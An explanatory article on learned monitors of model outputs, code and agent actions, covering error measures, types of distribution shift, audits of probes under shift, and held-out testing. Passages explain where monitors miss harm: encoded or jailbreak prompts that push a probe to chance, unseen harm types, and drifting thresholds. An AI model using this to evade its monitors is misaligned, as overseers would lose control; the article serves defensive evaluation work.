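# Distribution Shift and False Alarms in Learned Monitors of Model Outputs and Code

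## What a learned monitor does and how its errors are counted

A learned monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's text or a coding agent's actions and flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Companies run monitors beside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The monitor learns what counts as harmful from examples, usually ones labelled by people or other models. It can fail to flag a harmful item (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Both errors become harder to predict under distribution shift, when the material in use no longer resembles the examples.

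### Guard models, probes and written policies

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to label text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described an early one in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned a small general-purpose model of Meta's on three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies and kept the rest for evaluation. Each input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe". A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of that first token can serve as the score.

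A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, and these are the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the lists from a layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and train classifiers on them. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

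score = σ(b + (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: weight each token's activations, average over the passage, convert to a score. The monitored model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. The operator does need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model through someone else's interface generally lacks. Guard models have no such requirement. The four that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) evaluates classify from raw text alone.

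The remaining kind is a language model given a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional safety classifier, which is never given the policy. The classifier infers it from what the unsafe examples have in common and must be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard model takes the policy and the content as inputs and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy text, but checking each item takes more time and computing than with a traditional classifier.

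Guard models overlap with monitors that apply a written policy. Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as input, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned model. A useful distinction is whether what a monitor allows or forbids depends mostly on weights learned from labelled examples or on text that the operator can rewrite.

### Replies, code and actions

A monitor of replies judges what the model wrote, not what the user asked. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users generally seek information and assistants supply it. A harmful question, for example, may get a harmless refusal. The distinction matters for the evidence on probes, because Kramár and colleagues study only probes that read users' prompts and leave probes on model outputs to future work.

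A monitor of code reads a function, a file or a proposed change to a larger program. The purpose of the code is often unclear from the text alone. For example, an intruder doing reconnaissance can use the same script to check a network for open ports that the network's administrator uses for routine work.

A monitor of actions judges an agent's next step before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The monitor is a language model with a written policy that lists what to block, what to exempt and which systems count as trusted. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because they could contain hostile text. If the agent writes a script and then tries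 to run it, the monitor has to judge the script's contents, since the command that launches it reveals almost nothing about what it does.

### From input to consequence

In an invented example, an assistant writes a short script that collects the environment variables of the machine it runs on and sends them to an outside web address. These variables often hold passwords and access keys, which the operator's policy forbids sending out.

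With a guard model, the operator's software places the script and the list of categories into a template, and the model gives the token "unsafe" a probability of 0.83. This probability is the score, and the monitor flags the script because the score is above the operator's threshold of 0.7. A probe works the same way, except that its 0.83 comes from the formula above. A language model with a written policy typically returns a decision without a score, as Kramár and colleagues note of the prompted models they test. Operators can also use different kinds of monitor in sequence. Kramár and colleagues give a probe two thresholds. Items below the lower one pass, items above the upper one count as harmful, and a slower language model decides about those in between.

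Operators decide separately what happens after a monitor flags something. Anthropic's monitor blocks the action, returns the reason to the agent, and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. A milder response is to add a warning. A separate detector in the same product scans web pages and files before they reach the agent, and if one appears to contain planted instructions, the detector adds a warning and lets the content through. Other operators send flagged items to a human reviewer, or let a reply go out while a slower check is still running.

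The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the monitor raises a flag. For Anthropic's agent, a false alarm usually means one retry. If every flag ended the session, the same number of false alarms would make the agent unusable for long tasks.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the monitor in the invented case screens 10,000 scripts, and careful reviewers later establish the correct label of each. The table of outcomes, known as a confusion matrix, might look like this:

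| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80 / 100 | 80% | recall, true positive rate |
| Miss rate | 20 / 100 | 20% | false negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | 198 / 9,900 | 2% | false positive rate |
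| Precision | 80 / 278 | 29% | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | 100 / 10,000 | 1% | prevalence |

Error rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, which is 2% here. But 198 of the 278 flags, or 71%, are false, and a reviewer working through the queue will notice that second figure. The two figures differ so widely because harmless scripts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 ("Setting the threshold" gives the formula for precision at low base rates). Accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor labels correctly, is misleading here because this monitor scores 97.8%, while one that never flagged anything would score 99%. Many papers on guard models report F1, which combines precision and detection rate as 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). In this example F1 is 0.42.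 Because F1 includes precision, it depends on the base rate of the test set, and a value from a test set that is half harmful does not carry over to traffic that is 1% harmful.

The base rate refers to the items the monitor screens, which may be a small part of all activity. Claude Code allows file reads and ordinary edits inside the project folder without calling the monitor, so harmful actions are presumably more common among the actions the monitor screens than among all the agent's actions.

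A single false-alarm rate also averages over different kinds of harmless items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model trained on synthetic prompts, divides its harmless examples into everyday requests and requests that are close to a particular forbidden category in topic or wording, and treats false alarms on each as a separate failure. In the invented case, 400 of the 9,900 harmless scripts might be legitimate security tests. If the monitor flags 150 of those and 48 of the other 9,500, the security team sees a false-alarm rate of 37.5% and everyone else sees about 0.5%, although the overall rate is still 2%.

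A false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token, per reply, per action or per session. Some monitors score a reply while the model is still producing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a variant that does this token by token, which allows the operator to cut a reply off partway. In its evaluation of such monitors, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an example as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time, so a single harmless reply has many chances to be wrongly flagged. If a monitor made 200 independent checks on a reply, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of harmless replies. The real share would be lower because scores for neighbouring tokens tend to move together.

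### Moving the threshold and improving the score

The operator of the invented monitor can change the threshold without touching the monitor itself. The same 10,000 scripts, with the same scores, would then give different counts:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | 40 | 55% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 198 | 80% | 2% |
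| 0.5 | 90 | 594 | 90% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 96 | 1,980 | 96% | 20% |

Plotting the detection rate (vertical) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the monitor flags everything. Flagging at random gives the diagonal between those corners. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, which never slopes downwards, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful scripts never reduces the number of false alarms and nearly always increases it.

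Improving the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together requires a different score. Suppose a retrained monitor, at some threshold, flags 85 of the harmful scripts (85%) and 99 of the harmless ones (1%). The old monitor detects only 80% even at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the new result lies above and to the left of its curve. The developer must have changed how the monitor ranks scripts, through better training data, a larger model or more context about each script. A vendor who announces a higher detection rate without the false-alarm rate may have built a better monitor or may only have changed the threshold.

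Some monitors offer only a few points on the curve. The full-reply variant of Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe, so the operator has a threshold with two settings. A language model that returns only yes or no gives a single point, which the operator can shift by rewording the instructions. For example, Anthropic instructs a model to "err on the side of blocking" in a quick first check, then uses a second pass with more careful reasoning to review whatever the first flags.

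AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if three harmful scripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful script scores higher in 10 of the 12 harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

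AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which limits what an operator can conclude from it. Halving all seven scores keeps every pair in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. Joining the points in the table above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96, which most readers would consider excellent, yet at a threshold of 0.7, seven in ten of the monitor's flags are false.

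### Three kinds of distribution shift

Every rate so far applies to one particular dataset. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of item x and correct label y occurs. The paper sorts the simple cases by which part of that distribution changes and which stays fixed. Change that develops over time in a deployed monitor's traffic is usually called drift.

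In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of a label given the item, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a company might train its monitor on Python and JavaScript before its engineers start using Rust. The mix of programs changes, but the same programs break the policy as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the entire population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. The shift would be global if a new version of a coding assistant formatted everything differently, and local if one team moved to Rust.

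The base rate may also change. Suppose the company opens a free tier and harmful scripts rise from 1% to 10% of the total, while harmful and harmless scripts each look the same as before. Then P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that it is also called label shift or target shift. Out of 10,000 scripts, 1,000 would now be harmful, and the monitor would flag 800 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 9,000 harmless ones. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, but precision rises from 29% to 82%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y | x) can change under this kind of shift. In this example, an ambiguous script is more likely to be harmful than it was before.

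The meaning of the label may also change. For example, a policy that let agents install any public software package until yesterday may permit only those on an approved list from today. The agents issue the same commands in the same proportions, but P(y | x) is different. This is called concept shift. The monitor's scores don't change, so some of the installs it correctly let through yesterday would count as misses today. A guard model or a probe needs to be retrained on new labels, but if the monitor is a language model with a written policy, the operator can begin by editing the policy.

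Real changes usually mix these types of shift. If the engineers who take up Rust also write more of the risky low-level code, the inputs and the base rate change together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* keeps the categories from overlapping by stipulating that covariate shift must also alter P(x | y), and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* notes that, under its own assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues assign covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, as in fraud detection, and prior probability shift to problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Code screening has some of both causal directions, since the policy derives the label from what the code does, while an author's malicious purpose shapes the code.

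In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the cases where P(y | x) and P(x) both change, or where P(x | y) and P(y) both change, because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* finds no reason to think these cases are rare. For code, it seems safer to assume they are not, because a new tool and a new policy can easily arrive in the same month.

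Natural shift happens for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as programmers changing languages or a company gaining new customers. In deliberate evasion, someone adapts items to the monitor's decisions to get them through. Evasion can produce any of these kinds of shift and can make the errors far worse than those found in a test on natural shift.

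## How a change in inputs moves misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 on harmless scripts and 3 on harmful ones, and each set follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The operator will accept a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, the operator sets the threshold at 2.33. That threshold is 0.67 below the harmful mean, so 75% of harmful scripts score above it.

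Write μ₀ for the harmless mean, μ₁ for the harmful mean and t for the threshold. Then

false-alarm rate = Φ(μ₀ − t)

detection rate = Φ(μ₁ − t)

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. (√2 is the standard deviation of the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one.) AUROC here is 98%. Each error rate depends on the distance between one mean and the threshold, while AUROC depends only on the distance between the two means. A shift can therefore ruin the error rates without touching AUROC. Real scores are messier than this, especially in the tails, but that last point holds for any distribution.

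### The same monitor under different shifts

Suppose an update to the coding assistant makes its scripts longer, and the scores of harmful and harmless scripts all rise by 0.5. The false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 3.4% and the detection rate from 75% to 88%, while AUROC stays at 98%. If 100 of every 10,000 scripts are harmful, the monitor now raises about 333 false alarms instead of 98, and precision falls from 43% to 21%. Raising the threshold to 2.83 restores both original rates exactly.

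If every score had fallen by 0.5, the false-alarm rate would have dropped to 0.2% and the detection rate to 57%. A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one because reviewers would see a shorter queue with fewer false alarms and have little reason to complain.

Suppose now that the assistant stays the same but a new kind of harm appears. The monitor learned from scripts that steal passwords, and agents begin to write scripts that delete backups, which score 1.5 on average. The monitor detects only 20% of these. The false-alarm rate stays the same because the harmless scripts have not changed. AUROC for the new kind is 86%, and changing the threshold cannot improve it. To detect 75% of the backup-deleting scripts, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.83 and flag 20% of all harmless scripts.

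The operator may not notice any of this. If the new kind makes up a tenth of all harmful scripts, AUROC over the whole mixture is still 97%, and flags per 10,000 scripts fall from about 173 to about 167, which is well within ordinary variation.

In the last case only the harmless scores rise, by 0.5, perhaps because engineers have started doing more system administration, which looks more like an attack. As before, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, and the operator raises the threshold to 2.83 to bring it back to 1%. But the harmful scores have not moved this time, so detection falls to 57% for familiar harm and 9% for the new kind.

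| Situation | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection, familiar harm | Detection, new harm | AUROC, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift in harmless scores | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 20% | 98% / 86% |
| All scores up 0.5 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 88% | 37% | 98% / 86% |
| Same, threshold raised | 2.83 | 1% | 75% | 20% | 98% / 86% |
| Harmless scores up 0.5 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 75% | 20% | 96% / 76% |
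| Same, threshold raised | 2.83 | 1% | 57% | 9% | 96% / 76% |

An operator who labels only harmless traffic cannot tell the second row from the fourth, because both have a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and seem to need the same correction. In one case the correction only gives up an unexpected gain, but in the other it lowers detection by 18 points. Only recent harmful examples would let the operator distinguish the two, and these are hard to find at a base rate of 1%.

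Sometimes only part of the harmless traffic shifts. Suppose a new team writes 5% of the harmless scripts, and its scripts' scores average 1.5. The monitor flags 20% of that team's scripts, which doubles the overall false-alarm rate to 2%. Raising the threshold to 2.65 brings the overall rate back to 1%, but the monitor then catches only 64% of familiar harm and still flags about one in eight of the new team's scripts.

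### Ranking failure and threshold failure

In a threshold failure, harmful items score above harmless ones as reliably as before, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. In a ranking failure, harmful items score above harmless ones less reliably. The uniform rise of 0.5 causes only a threshold failure, the backup-deleting scripts cause a ranking failure, and a rise in only the harmless scores causes both.

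A threshold failure needs a new threshold or recalibration, which takes some recent labelled data but doesn't change the monitor itself ("Detecting drift in use and recalibrating" covers the methods). A ranking failure needs a different score, which means changing the monitor. One common cause of ranking failures is that the monitor learned a shortcut, a feature that correlated with harm in the training data but no longer does.

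To find out which failure has occurred, the operator can take a labelled sample of the new traffic and measure the best detection rate that any threshold gives at the permitted false-alarm rate. If the current threshold detects less than this, the difference is due to the threshold. If it detects more, it is exceeding the permitted false-alarm rate. Any drop from the detection rate before the shift to this best rate is due to worse ranking. AUROC is a less sensitive measure for this purpose. When the harmless scores rise by 0.5, AUROC falls only from 98% to 96%, while detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 75% to 57%.

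Which repairs can work also depends on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. When only the mix of classes changed, reweighting the old data restored precision, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct label for a given input changed, reweighting could not help because the old data held no information about the change. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped at a shift of 5%, but at 10% the recalibrated classifier declined every request.

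### An audit that measured the failures separately

Most evaluations report a single number under shift, which doesn't show which failure caused it. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) evaluates ranking, calibration and threshold transfer separately. Calibration here means that scores can serve as probabilities, so that about 80% of items scoring 0.8 are harmful.

The main score that Luo and colleagues test comes from a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. When a language model processes text, each token draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, called attention weights. Luo and colleagues insert three learned vectors at a fixed place ahead of the user's prompt and record how strongly the last token attends to them in every part of the model that computes attention. A classifier built from decision trees turns these measurements into a score between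 0 and 1. The fixed place matters because many earlier scores use attention at positions that move when the prompt changes, which makes it hard to separate a change in the prompt from a change in what the probe measures.

The probe was trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public set of labelled prompts, with another 774 safe and 2,671 harmful ones held back. Everything was then frozen except the inputs, which were changed to include paraphrases, translations, text in simple encodings, and WildJailbreak, a public collection with many prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

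They applied every transformation to both harmless and harmful prompts, because a detector can score well by recognizing the transformation if only one class has it. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the probe's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but a simple statistic of character frequencies, with no language model, scored at least 0.997 by detecting the encoding. When they encoded both classes, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance.

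The results on the other inputs were less drastic. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the score, read as a probability, and the actual share of harmful items. "Old threshold" is 0.5, and "new threshold" is the one Luo and colleagues refitted on a labelled subset of the new data.

| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
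| BeaverTails, held back | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 at the frozen threshold falls further than AUROC does. This seems too strong for their own probe. F1 and AUROC are on different scales, and F1 also changes with the base rate, which was 78% in the held-out BeaverTails prompts. When they reweighted each dataset so that half its weight was harmful, the best BeaverTails threshold transferred almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak against 0.796 for the best threshold there. Part of the problem also existed before any shift, since the raw score was poorly calibrated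 even on BeaverTails. Calibrating it on BeaverTails raised F1 on WildJailbreak from 0.559 to 0.667 without using any WildJailbreak labels.

Thresholds did fail for other scores in the same audit. The worst of the six had an F1 of 0.420 on the reweighted WildJailbreak data, where a better threshold would have given 0.725. Calibration was also unreliable as a general fix. The adjustment fitted on BeaverTails cut the calibration error on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.146, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on the English round trip, where the scores had needed no adjustment.

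The most worrying result for an operator comes from setting a threshold on harmless data alone, a popular method because harmless examples are plentiful. Luo and colleagues took 500 safe prompts and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. On new prompts from the same source, the false-alarm rate was 1.2%, close to the intended 1%. On WildJailbreak, the false-alarm rate was 0.2%, but the detection rate was only 3%, compared with 25% for a threshold suited to that data.

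The invented monitor behaves the same way when all its scores fall by 0.5: its false-alarm rate is lower than expected, but it misses far more harm. The probe's misses came from both its threshold and its ranking. A better threshold would have raised detection by 22 percentage points, but the probe would still have missed three quarters of the harmful prompts. Catching more of those would require a better ranking.

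The method's statistical guarantee offers little protection. It allows the true false-alarm rate to exceed the target by up to √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of calibration prompts and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 500 prompts and 95% confidence, this is 6 points, so a 1% target guarantees only that the rate is at most 7%. Any shift in harmless scores adds another term, the largest gap between their old and new cumulative distributions. For the invented monitor whose harmless scores rise by 0.5, that term is 20 points, although the false-alarm rate rose by only 2.4 points.

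How well a classifier ranks outputs after a shift also depends on choices that make no difference on familiar data. Two linear classifiers trained on the same attention measurements matched the decision trees on BeaverTails, with an AUROC of about 0.98. Across the shifted datasets, they averaged 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees. Results also varied among the five models tested, with AUROCs on WildJailbreak ranging from 0.60 to 0.85, and Llama was the best case. A developer could have learned little from the BeaverTails results about which of these options would work best on shifted data.

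The paper's title refers to a separate problem, which moving the threshold cannot fix. The probe learned to recognize harmful requests, which is different from recognizing the ones that succeed in getting a harmful reply, though an operator might assume it does both. Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful requests reworded to get past the model's safety training, 27 of which succeeded. Within this group, the successful requests mostly scored below the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, a filter using the score blocked 42.5% of the failed requests and 14.8% of the successful ones. The filter still caught about 2.6 times as many successful requests as random blocking would have for the same number of false alarms. A classifier trained on whether requests succeeded reached an AUROC of 0.930 from the same internal measurements, so they contained the information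 needed to predict success, but the probe's training labels had not taught it to use that information.

This second finding rests on 27 successes and on automated judges that often disagreed with each other. The results on shift are more reliable in that respect, because they use labels for the prompts themselves and need no judge of the replies. But the score reads prompts before the model answers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a monitor of outputs or code. WildJailbreak also differs from BeaverTails in many ways at once, so the damage is hard to attribute to any one of them. The Japanese translations, which the table omits, produced an AUROC of 0.228, and Luo and colleagues attribute this to a translation program that made all prompts sound alike.

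### The classical bound on error in a new domain

All of these measurements needed labels from the new data. Theorists have long tried to limit how badly a classifier can do on new data before anyone labels it. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In slightly simplified notation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

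new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

Error means the share of all items that the classifier labels wrongly, and "old" refers to the domain that supplied the training labels.

D measures how much the two domains differ for the type of classifier in use. Two classifiers of that type, such as two linear probes, may disagree more often on new data than on old data, or less often. D is twice the largest difference between those two disagreement rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Computing D requires no labels.

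The square-root term accounts for the risk that a sample is unrepresentative. It decreases with m, the number of unlabelled items from each domain, and increases with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is.

λ is the combined error, old plus new, of the single classifier that does best on both domains together.

The proof compares the monitor with the best joint classifier. On new data, the monitor's error is at most that classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½D higher than on old data, where it is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

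λ is there for concept shift. If a new policy forbids installations that were allowed before and make up 5% of an agent's commands, D is zero, because the commands are the same. But any classifier must get that 5% wrong under one policy or the other, so λ is at least 0.05. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that bringing two domains closer together may not help if no classifier does well on both.

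Even if the bound can be computed, it has a drawback for a monitor because it limits total error, which is one minus accuracy and just as misleading at a low base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the invented monitor mislabels 1.2% of scripts. If every harmful script turned into the backup-deleting kind, detection would fall from 75% to 20%, but total error would rise only to 1.8%. The term ½D could not exceed 0.01, because only 1% of the traffic would have changed. An operator could apply the bound to harmful items alone, but would then need a sample of the new harmful items, which the operator doesn't have.

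Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type. They left it out, ignored λ as negligible for their task, and replaced D with an approximation that errs on the low side. Even so, the distance alone was well above ½ for a classifier trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing reviews. They acknowledged this and used the formula only to show which changes make error rise or fall. They also point out that anyone with enough labelled new data to estimate λ would not need to rely on the old classifier.

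Later bounds have mostly inherited these problems. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 of them. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new domain, and none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks that classify digits and X-rays, and all four allowed an error above 100%. They made some of the bounds tight by using part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. But these bounds still assumed that the correct label for a given input stays the same and that every input in the new domain could also have appeared in the old one. A new kind of harm may well violate the second assumption.

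Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a more usable bound by not trying to cover the worst case. They train a second classifier to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. They then assume that the first classifier's error rises no more from old data to new than its disagreement with the second does. On 11 image datasets, excluding training methods designed to make the two domains look alike, the bound held in at least 98.9% of cases. It exceeded the true error by an average of 15 percentage points in one version and 28 in another, which is good by the standards of the field but far too loose for holding false alarms at 1%. Rosenfeld and Garg also state that no bound under shift is possible without assumptions.

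Much tighter guarantees exist for monitors that face no shift. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, derive limits on the error of fine-tuned guard models, some of them close to the measured error. These limits hold as long as the monitored model, its decoding procedure, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts stay the same. If a change to any of these alters the mix of prompts and replies, the operator has to recompute the guarantee on a fresh labelled sample. Thresholds can also require new labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when inputs and labels may change together in any way, a labelled sample of the new data can certify a threshold for each class but unlabelled data cannot, although it can show that the inputs have moved.

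## Testing a monitor on inputs unlike its training data

Before deploying a monitor, developers rarely have labelled data from the conditions in which it will be used. The best substitute is to hold out some existing data from training and test on that, but the result depends heavily on which data they hold out. Developers usually hold out a random sample of rows. This sample comes from the same sources as the training data and contains the same kinds of harm and harmless work, so testing on it doesn't measure how well the monitor handles distribution shift.

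### What to hold out

Suppose the company in the invented case has 40,000 labelled scripts from eight sources: four of its own teams, two public malware collections, a set that a language model wrote, and logs from a customer's pilot project. It can train the monitor on seven sources, test it on the eighth, and repeat until it has tested on all eight. If the monitor detects 95% of malicious scripts in a random held-out sample but 60% in a malware collection left out of training, part of what it learned applies only to the sources in its training data.

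Leaving one source out of training does not test the monitor on a new kind of harm if the other sources contain the same kind. To find out how the monitor would have handled the backup-deleting scripts without having trained on any, the company has to remove them from every source, retrain the monitor, and test it on them.

The company also needs to hold out harmless specialist work, such as authorized security tests and database maintenance, because a random sample contains little of it. Developers can also split code data by date (covered in "Monitors that read code for vulnerabilities and malicious behaviour"). Some ready-made tests of unfamiliar inputs exist, such as the MOOD benchmark (covered in "Training and designing a monitor for unfamiliar inputs"). The company should delete duplicates before any split, because a script that appears in two sources could otherwise end up in both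 the training and test data.

Each round of such a test trains a new monitor, and the company will probably deploy another one, trained on all eight sources. The results therefore describe the training method and are only indirect evidence about the deployed monitor. A company that buys a guard model usually can't run this test because it doesn't know what the training data contained. Instead, it has to collect or write test items that the vendor could not have used.

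### Fixing the threshold and reporting uncertainty

The developer should set the threshold before scoring any held-out data, using a calibration set from the training sources. An operator facing new traffic has no labels for choosing the best threshold, so if the developer chooses it after scoring the held-out data, the test will show a rate that the operator won't get. The same goes for other choices that affect the score, such as which layer a probe reads.

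Each held-out set needs its own detection rate or false-alarm rate, with a confidence interval. If the monitor flags 12 of 400 harmless database scripts, the measured false-alarm rate is 3%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. If it flags none of n scripts, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports this bound for a system that screens biological design plans. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its refusal rate. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, an evaluation needs at least 299 harmless items with no false alarms, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

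These formulas assume independent items. The 288 plans vary the gene location, the inserted material and the cell type within fixed templates, and *BioFirewall* acknowledges that they are not independent draws from real research. A thousand variations on ten scripts give much less information than a thousand different scripts, but the interval does not reflect that difference.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

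The most thorough test of this kind that holds out whole data sources from training is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), instructions planted in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include business emails and ordinary requests to a chatbot. Fomin trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the user's message in each sample.

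The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the developer divides the samples into five random parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been tested. It was 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset (two nearly identical ones counted as one, so there were 17 rounds). AUROC fell to 0.912. It also fell for three other models, from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. These three models' scores on left-out datasets may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer for each model by its accuracy on those datasets.

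For the six datasets with official test sets, the accuracy of the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5 fell by between 1 and 25 points:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Half harmful | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | All harmful | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% harmful | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
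| enron | All harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% harmful | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% harmful | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

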